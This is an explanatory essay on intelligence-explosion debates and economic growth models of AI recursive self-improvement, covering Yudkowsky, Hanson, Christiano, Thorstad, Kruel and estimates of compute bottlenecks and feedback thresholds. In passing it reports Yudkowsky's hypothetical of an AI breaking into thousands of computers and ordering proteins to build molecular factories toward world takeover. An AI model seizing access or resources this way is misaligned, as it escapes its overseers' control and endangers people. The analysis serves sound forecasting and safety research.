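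Feedback alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because the growth formula based on Bostrom's equation also allows a system to keep improving more slowly than exponentially. Yudkowsky himself doubted that such equations could describe a self-improving AI, since he expected progress to come in jumps.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to get better algorithms or more computing power. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

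The delay before each return matters too. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerged late. If k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would get returns sooner from better code or rented servers than from a new chip factory. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent an hour, with the gains reinvested, grows about 6,300-fold in a year. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to start with its own code and existing computers, and his argument didn't depend on Moore's law continuing.

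By 2013 he was less definite about the timing. He wrote that an AI might spend anything from seconds to years improving itself before it counted as superintelligent.

### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky had no self-improving AI to study, so he looked at how natural selection had produced human intelligence. If intelligence gets steeply harder to improve, evolution should have slowed down as our ancestors became more intelligent. By his rough dates, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. Brain size grew at a roughly constant or slightly increasing rate, and human brains are only about four times as large as those of chimpanzees.

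Yudkowsky also argued that better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable during human evolution. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work on 19 per cent instead of 20. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total.

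One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger, hiding the fact that intelligence was becoming harder to improve. Yudkowsky agreed that selection had probably become stronger, but argued that the benefit of each mutation can't have become tiny. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With a 0.03 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.06 per cent and the time is 87,500 generations, or more than two million years at 25 years per generation.

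This calculation concerns reproductive success, which may not correspond to thinking ability. Yudkowsky conceded that if people preferred mates who seemed even slightly more intelligent, small mental improvements could have greatly increased reproductive success, an advantage that an AI working on a technical problem does not get.

Language is a more serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's argument. It lets humans pass on what they learn, and much of their advantage over chimpanzees may come from the knowledge that millions of people have accumulated this way. A species can gain language only once. Yudkowsky replied that humans might be only just past the threshold, since they can talk but can't copy a skill from one brain to another, as AIs might. He admitted that growth records can hardly settle whether a gain will be repeated.

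The fossil evidence therefore counts against a steep rise in difficulty up to human intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about the difficulty beyond that level. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level. He also expected engineers to find designs that natural selection can't reach. For example, freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because a half-evolved wheel is useless, but an engineer can plan the whole wheel in advance.

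### Why one system might pull ahead

Even if the returns were large, many AIs might improve together by learning from each other. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year when Yudkowsky wrote, against 3 per cent in Australia, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, so they fell further behind humans. Yudkowsky expected AIs to be more like humans and chimpanzees than like countries. He thought their designs would differ so much that an improvement to one might be useless to another, and that the leading projects might keep their methods secret.

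Fast progress would also turn a small lead into a large one. A project that is seven days ahead has little advantage if the remaining work takes ten years, but if that work takes three days, the project can finish it before its rivals start it. Yudkowsky gave the deliberately extreme example of a trick that produces superintelligence within five seconds of its discovery. Nobody else is likely to find it in the same five seconds. He therefore expected a single winner mostly because he expected large returns.

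A sudden supply of computing power could have a similar effect. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had planned. It might then rent, or break into, ten thousand times as many computers. Even if that made it only ten times faster, the work would take five years. Every later improvement to its code would also have a larger effect, because the code would run on more machines.

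He didn't think the rest of humanity would be as strong a competitor as its numbers suggest. Most people don't work on AI, and scientists spend years learning what others already know. He had the impression that science was advancing at a roughly constant rate despite a huge increase in the number of scientists. He also cited the chess game in which Kasparov beat thousands of people, but he later added a note that Kasparov had apparently been reading his opponents' online discussions during the game, which weakens the example.

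### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to use its tools to make better tools, and to keep the improvements secret until it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would improve each other. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of a modern computer would have helped them much, because a tool also depends on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

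Hanson thought a mind works well because it gets many details right. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. If Lenat was right that knowledge is the bottleneck, a clever new architecture won't produce a sudden leap. Hanson also compared a mind to a city. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people there interact. Cities work because people have got many interdependent details right, so nobody expects a deep theory of cities to make one suddenly far better than the rest.

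Hanson then listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be larger if past winners have more resources for the next round, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if competitors can copy each other, use the same standards, buy each other's products or own shares in each other. The earliest form of life on our branch seems to have wiped out every other form, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

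He based his growth forecast on four earlier transitions to faster growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimated from their pattern that another would be well overdue within a century, and that the economy would then double every week to a month instead of roughly every fifteen years. An economy that doubles monthly grows about 4,000-fold in a year. He imagined this growth coming from software copies of human brains, which would let people turn computers into skilled workers.

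Hanson defended this method by arguing that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky objected that we can't expect a trend produced by unchanging brains to continue once the brains change. People also choose different trends to extend. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law, while someone else classed the singularity with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky's method avoids this arbitrary choice, but he predicted only a direction ("way up"), whereas Hanson gave numbers.

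### Shared facts and different readings

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed on most of the facts. Both accepted that humans had left chimpanzees behind, that Engelbart hadn't taken over the world, and that modern economies share knowledge. Yudkowsky also accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added several, including how much the competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought these two factors, together with the advantage that past winners carry into the next round, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson didn't see why AIs would have more of this advantage than teams of human toolmakers.

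Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the size of past transitions. Hanson read Yudkowsky as predicting that the arrival of humans was a much bigger change than farming or industry, and objected that all three had raised growth rates by similar amounts. He also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been thinking of farming. Hanson was measuring population and the use of resources, while Yudkowsky was interested in the process that designs things, so the same history could support both views.

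They also disagreed about Cyc. Yudkowsky suggested replacing all the English words in a program with random symbols to see what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought most of Cyc's supposed knowledge would prove empty. Hanson answered that random symbols would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation too. Language models have since partly supported both views. They needed a vast amount of content, as Hanson expected, but they learned it from text by a general method instead of having it entered by hand.

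Hanson conceded that observers who lived before humans might not have had enough evidence to predict them. Yudkowsky conceded that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code. By 2013, the chess example and Hanson's arguments had convinced Yudkowsky that a takeoff shared among many AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

### Fast growth without a sudden jump

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that AI could speed up its own development, but denied that this implies a sudden jump. He argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that an AI that is very good at improving itself will probably come after one that is somewhat worse at it. People will already be using the worse one, so research and the economy will be moving faster by the time the better one arrives, and its lead over everything else will be smaller.

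Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some period of four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the usual rate. If each doubling after the one-year doubling took half as long as the one before, the next ten would take less than a year in total and multiply output about a thousandfold. A takeoff can therefore be continuous and still leave people very little time to react near the end.

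The Chicago reactor is a useful model of this disagreement. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. When k is below 1, each neutron from outside leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself. That is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. As the physicists slowly withdrew the control rod, the neutron level rose and settled several times before the reaction sustained itself. If AI follows a similar path, it will greatly multiply the effect of human researchers' work before it can keep improving without them. But a single discovery that raised k from 0.5 to 1.5 would skip that stage. Yudkowsky expected a jump of roughly this kind when an AI first understood AI theory as well as human researchers do.

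Christiano also explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. Natural selection wasn't selecting for skill at science or technology, so these abilities could improve abruptly once it began to favour related skills. AI developers look for useful abilities at every stage, so they should find the weaker versions first. On this explanation, human evolution gives much less support to the idea of a sudden jump in AI, but the explanation doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's evidence that brains weren't getting steeply harder to improve.

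### Chalmers's structural obstacles

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers, who supported the idea of an intelligence explosion, considered three structural obstacles to it. There might be no intelligence much above ours. There might be higher levels that humans can't reach because they can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. Or people might build such a machine, but each later generation might improve by less than the one before.

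Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the upper limit of intelligence. He also thought people could probably overcome the second obstacle by emulating a brain and then improving on it. A process that makes only small improvements might get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, but designers can also switch to a very different one. He considered diminishing returns the most serious obstacle, but argued that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, where an average person would have produced nothing important.

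In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the Turing example can't show that returns will stay high through many generations, because it comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He also objected that intelligence is not the same as design ability, since plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. But Chalmers also argued, in reply to the objection from diminishing returns, that even a limited gain in intelligence could have some of the effects of an explosion if it came with a large gain in speed.

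### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad was willing to assume that AI would approach human intelligence, but he doubted that its intelligence would then keep growing faster until it was orders of magnitude greater than that of humans. Rapid growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed instead. Thorstad therefore asked for much stronger evidence than a few years of rapid progress.

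Thorstad's main reason for doubt was that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. The research needed to keep computer chips improving at the pace of Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argued that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than the people who study it.

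The best reply is that a self-improving AI would also supply more research. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the last. If each doubling also increased the supply of research by more than 14 per cent, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad's figures neither rule this out nor establish it, because they show only how much research each doubling required, not how much it could supply.

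Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

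Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Each 400-point gain in a chess player's rating multiplies the ratio of their expected score to the same opponent's by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Better software can also reduce the hardware needed. Yudkowsky noted that Deep Blue had used 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program that was far better than Kasparov needed only 2.8 billion. Neither point provides the measure of intelligence Thorstad demands, on which gains lead to proportionate gains in the ability to design AI.

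He also objected that there are physical limits. Transistors are approaching the size of atoms, smaller ones are hard to cool, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel had given a partial answer in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), which argued only for machines with 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. Because neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, Loosemore and Goertzel thought electronics could run a similar system a thousand times faster. Delays due to the speed of light might eventually matter, but it would be a strange coincidence if they did so just above the speed of the brain. This argument makes a large increase in speed plausible, but it doesn't support unlimited growth.

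### Slow experiments and internal bandwidth

A single bottleneck can cancel most of the benefit of faster thinking. Thorstad gave the example of a program in which nine tenths of the work can be sped up and one tenth can't. Even if the nine tenths took no time, the program would run only ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part might be training runs, chip manufacturing or physical experiments.

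Loosemore and Goertzel replied that laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, not about how slowly nature works. They thought it implausible that laboratories had reached the limits of talent and experimental speed at the same time, so more scientists, or more intelligent ones, would find faster ways to experiment. For example, an AI might get the same information from clever tests on a tiny sample instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow.

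The argument from coincidence is weak, because a well-run laboratory divides its money between scientists and equipment until an extra dollar spent on either would produce the same progress. Both can then limit progress at once without any coincidence. Yudkowsky offered better evidence, which is that most laboratories close at night. If equipment were the main limit, they would keep it running, as the operators of particle accelerators and large telescopes do. He concluded that most fields depend more on researchers' thinking than on their instruments, but that a much faster thinker could still spend a long time waiting for results. Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that they couldn't tell in advance which experiments an AI could speed up.

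Loosemore and Goertzel considered bandwidth, the rate at which information can move, as a separate obstacle. They thought communication between AIs was unlikely to hold up research, because the AIs could divide the work into parts and do them separately. Communication inside one AI could be harder to expand. If every item in its working memory had to connect directly to every other, 1,000 items would need about 500,000 connections, and 10,000 items would need about 50 million. They expected that an AI could still think much faster before this became a problem. They thereby conceded that thinking faster may be easier than thinking about more things at once.

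### Whether improvements pay for themselves

Alexander Kruel argued in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011) that a self-improving AI might find that the next improvement isn't worth looking for. He compared intelligence to a searchlight for finding discoveries. If each discovery makes the light 10 per cent brighter but the next one is twice as far away, each search takes longer than the last. A rational AI might then pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has, or buy better sensors instead.

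Kruel also suspected that important discoveries depend largely on luck, which more intelligence may not improve. Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution is relevant because evolution produced large gains in intelligence through luck and selection, without foresight. This suggests that useful improvements weren't extremely rare up to the human level, though they may be rarer above it.

Another reply is that an AI can find an improvement once and use it many times. Yudkowsky gave the example of a $1 million innovation that makes a company's processes 1 per cent better, which is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, a faster algorithm that isn't worth finding for one computer may be worth finding for a million. Kruel could still be right if the effort needed to find improvements grows faster than the number of machines that can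 use them.

Like Chollet, Kruel stressed that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He imagined an emulated adult who wants to become good at seduction but has only an internet connection. However fast the emulation thinks, it has to wait for people to respond. Kruel also asked why no program had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero has since done so by playing against itself, but the emulation can't practise seduction that way because it can't generate other people's real reactions.

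Getting resources may be slow for the same reason. Without advanced nanotechnology, Kruel argued, an AI would have to rely on existing chip makers and human workers. It couldn't use the intelligence it would gain from new computers to get those computers. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could order custom proteins from laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours, and use them to build molecular factories. Hanson replied that a few such proteins might not be enough to take over the world.

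Yudkowsky thought such factories might follow soon after a computer could predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, largely solved that problem for single proteins in 2020, but this didn't by itself lead to molecular factories. Designing them also requires other abilities, which Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to have. Renting computers is a much simpler way to get around Kruel's circle, as long as the AI can earn more than the rent.

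### The positions compared

| Position | What limits growth | How local | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Little, once reinvestment sustains itself | Probably one system | Weeks or hours in 2008; seconds to years in 2013 |
| Hanson | The need for many separate improvements | Spread across the economy | Output doubles every week to a month |
| Christiano | What slightly weaker AI can already do | Spread across the economy | Very fast, after slower doublings |
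| Loosemore and Goertzel | Hardware at first, perhaps experiments later | Large teams and many copies | Uncertain; even a century would count |
| Thorstad | Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physics | Slower growth gives rivals time to compete | Early gains may be rapid, then slow |
| Kruel | Search costs, feedback and resources | Dependent on the wider economy | Probably gradual |

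## When AI research feeds on itself: the growth models

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next, and neither had direct data. Economists have since broken the question into quantities that AI companies could measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists combine these quantities in a model and make a first attempt to estimate them.

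### The core loop

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods let a company train an equally capable AI with half the computing power, or "compute". By the economists' figures, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

Higher efficiency leads to more capable AI, because a company can train a better model with the compute it already has. The better model then helps researchers find further efficiency improvements. The economists call this the core feedback loop. Efficiency also affects its own growth, even without AI's help. Earlier discoveries can make later ones easier by giving people something to build on, or harder by using up the easy gains.

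The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

a + b × c > 1

where

- a is the self-feedback elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement when efficiency rises by 1 per cent and AI capability stays the same.
- b is the percentage change in the rate of improvement when AI capability rises by 1 per cent.
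- c is the percentage change in AI capability when efficiency rises by 1 per cent.

The total is the 1 − β in the growth formula based on Bostrom's equation, so growth is exponential when the total is exactly 1. Two invented examples show growth on either side of this threshold.

- **A loop that fades.** Let a be 0.4, b be 0.5 and c be 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent, so after ten doublings it is a quarter of what it was.
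- **A loop that accelerates.** Raise b to 0.8 and leave the rest alone. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04. Each doubling raises the growth rate by about 3 per cent, so after ten doublings it is about a third higher.

AI that matches human researchers at every task wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because the total could still be below 1 if each discovery made the next one hard enough to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, and studies suggest it is also below 1 in AI software. Acceleration therefore depends on how much the core loop adds.

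Accelerating growth can stay finite even without a delay between improvements. In an example from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the yearly improvement is proportional to A × log A, where A is the level already reached.

### What can weaken or strengthen the loop

The elasticities can change as AI improves, and several factors in the AI's environment could lower them. This makes the rate claim measurable, because a slow or scarce input lowers b or c.

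The value of b depends on people, experiments and the compute available to run AI researchers. If AI can write code but can't tell which ideas are promising, the people who choose the ideas will hold up the rest of the work. New methods also need testing, which takes time and compute. The value of c depends on training compute and data, since a better training method may achieve little without good examples to learn from. If slow experiments reduced b in the accelerating example only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.7, the total would fall to 0.96 and growth would start to slow.

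AI may also speed up only part of the work, as in Thorstad's example of the program. The economists therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until a part that AI can't improve becomes the bottleneck. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

One test suggests that running AI agents for longer is a poor substitute for better researchers. METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People had improved the same code at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The agents' results come from a single run on a single task, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of research.

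*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* calculates how the time needed to train and test each new model limits acceleration. Suppose each gain in research ability leads to a further gain 1.2 times as large in the next generation of models, and a generation takes six months. The effect of an initial gain can then grow by at most 44 per cent a year (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), however much research a company does. Growth can be faster only if the company shortens the cycle or strengthens the feedback.

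Links to the outside world can also make up for a weak core loop. The condition for acceleration is equivalent to b × c / (1 − a) > 1, and in the fading example the left-hand side is 0.67. Suppose each extra per cent of capability raises the company's budget by half a per cent, and its stock of training compute grows in proportion to its budget. If compute raises capability as much as efficiency does, this second loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, bringing the total to 1.07, which is enough for acceleration. This loop is slower because it requires building chips and data centres.

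Companies can also strengthen each other's feedback loops. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 at that company and 0.4 at the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they turn each gain of 1 into a further gain of 1.1.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

The most disputed bottleneck is the compute that researchers use for experiments. An AI company could soon have millions of AI researchers but not millions of times as many chips. How much these researchers could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. This elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

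If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a growing supply of AI researchers can keep speeding up research on the same chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and research on a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that growth can be explosive in the complementary case only if a is greater than 1. Human researchers alone could then cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

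They estimated this elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. For 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. They used the same data in two models with different assumptions about what an experiment requires.

| What researchers need | Elasticity of substitution | Standard error |
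|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

In the first model, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This makes compute and labour look like strong substitutes. The second model counts how many experiments near the size of the company's largest AI model its research compute could run. The largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of each such experiment rose relative to wages. The companies kept paying for these experiments instead of relying more on labour, which makes the two look like complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution is negative, which the model doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

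Suppose a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. In the first model, its researchers have ten times as much compute to work with, but in the second they can run no more experiments than before. The first model is better if small tests reliably predict how a method will work at full size, and the second is better if they often don't.

The data don't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a different estimate, that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training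 runs used 10 per cent. The economists suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either.

### Davidson's reply to the compute objection

Sceptics have often borrowed estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital from other industries. In US manufacturing, it is about 0.7. If labour and compute carry equal weight in AI research, the same figure would mean that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress to only about six times today's pace.

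| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Small changes in the elasticity greatly change the maximum. Tom Davidson argued in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that the estimates from other industries are too low for AI research, because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers more intelligent. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's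 best.

Davidson also denied that a fixed amount of compute means a fixed number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. Davidson argued that progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck.

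This is his best argument, but it assumes that progress came from research rather than from larger training runs. If many methods help only in large models, larger training runs could have hidden a shortage of experiments.

He concluded that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute holds back an acceleration only in its later stages. But he gave only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year.

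### How much progress might fit into one year

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what would happen if a company replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They held compute constant and set the elasticity of substitution at 1.

| Assumption | Range | Median |
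|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Improvement possible before software reaches its limits | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | 10¹¹ times |
| Doublings of the pace of progress when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The returns to software research are the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles research labour, so progress accelerates if the returns exceed 1.

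Davidson and Houlden started from data on computer vision, which suggest returns of 1.4. They doubled this to 2.8 because better training makes AIs more capable as well as more numerous, and raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines for discovering new methods. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because some of the easiest improvements would be gone by 2030. Several of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between their median estimate of 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so the median is weak evidence that progress would accelerate.

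They estimated how far AI software could improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take 10²⁸ operations, against about 10²⁴ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. By these figures, AI could become 10,000 times more efficient at learning before it matched a person. They thought the brain was also far from the limit, partly because nobody lives long enough to give it as much data as it could use. Their range for the total possible improvement is mostly guesswork, and they called it a "massive remaining uncertainty".

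In the simulations, the company had about a 60 per cent chance of achieving more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of achieving more than ten. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together have produced per year recently.

Much of this result comes from the immediate speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress equal six years of software progress. At eight times the recent pace, those six years would take nine months even if progress never accelerated again. Fitting ten years of total progress into one year would require software to improve at an average of 20 times the recent pace, which the median speed-up can't produce without further acceleration.

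Less capable AIs will probably have found some of the easier improvements before full automation, leaving fewer for the fully automated company to find. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with gradual automation and got a similar overall result. But they also assumed that the company never pauses to let people understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

### Where software progress comes from

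The estimates of returns depend on how fast software has been improving, which is uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the evidence in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. Davidson and Houlden's starting point partly comes from similar calculations. Many earlier estimates for language models were closer to threefold.

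One common method tracks how much compute it takes to train models of similar ability. It can give absurd results when there are few models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million-fold in a year.

Even the tenfold estimate is hard to explain by new algorithms alone. At that rate, efficiency should have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, but the two models have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and write or generate examples of the tasks they care about. They also train small models on the output of large ones. An early model of this kind, DistilBERT, kept 97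 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. This comparison overstates the saving because it leaves out the compute used to train the original.

Another explanation is that some innovations help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with an older type of network called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, mostly from two innovations. Some of the progress that seemed to come from new discoveries may therefore have come from a few old ones that helped more as training runs grew. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the largest gains are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

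If this explanation is right, a company with fixed compute can't expect software to improve as quickly as it has in the past. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme illustration in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the extra efficiency.

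Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs. AIs doing research might also keep improving training data, perhaps by designing better exercises for other models to practise on. Nobody knows how much progress either approach could produce.

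Ho therefore corrected earlier forecasts in two ways. Faster software progress raises the estimated returns to research, but dependence on larger training runs lowers them. He concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, and gave about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year. This is within Davidson's range for a gain of the same size, even though Ho expected strong compute bottlenecks.

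### The 15 per cent threshold

The economists used data on current models to estimate whether the core loop has already reached the threshold. They first rewrote the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, based on estimates of software progress, staff numbers and computing capacity, so the return is 1.

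For the third term, they measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point on the index multiplies their measure of capability by the same amount. Across past models, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, which would be wrong if better methods help large models more than small ones.

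There was almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so they calculated how large it would have to be. They got 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15 per cent.

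To estimate the actual effect, the economists took as their baseline February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies then didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

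At that rate, doubling efficiency would add 4.5 points and raise research productivity by about 48 per cent. With a return to research of 1, productivity would have to double to keep the growth rate constant. The estimate suggests that the loop was helping AI progress but could not yet, on its own, make it accelerate.

The real effect may be smaller. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster staff don't speed up the part of research that depends on compute. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point.

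But the 9 per cent is an average, and the effect has probably been increasing. If Claude had made no difference over the first eight points and produced the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, while research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1. Each point then has to add only about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. But research effort may have grown faster than the economists assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would be 15 per cent again.

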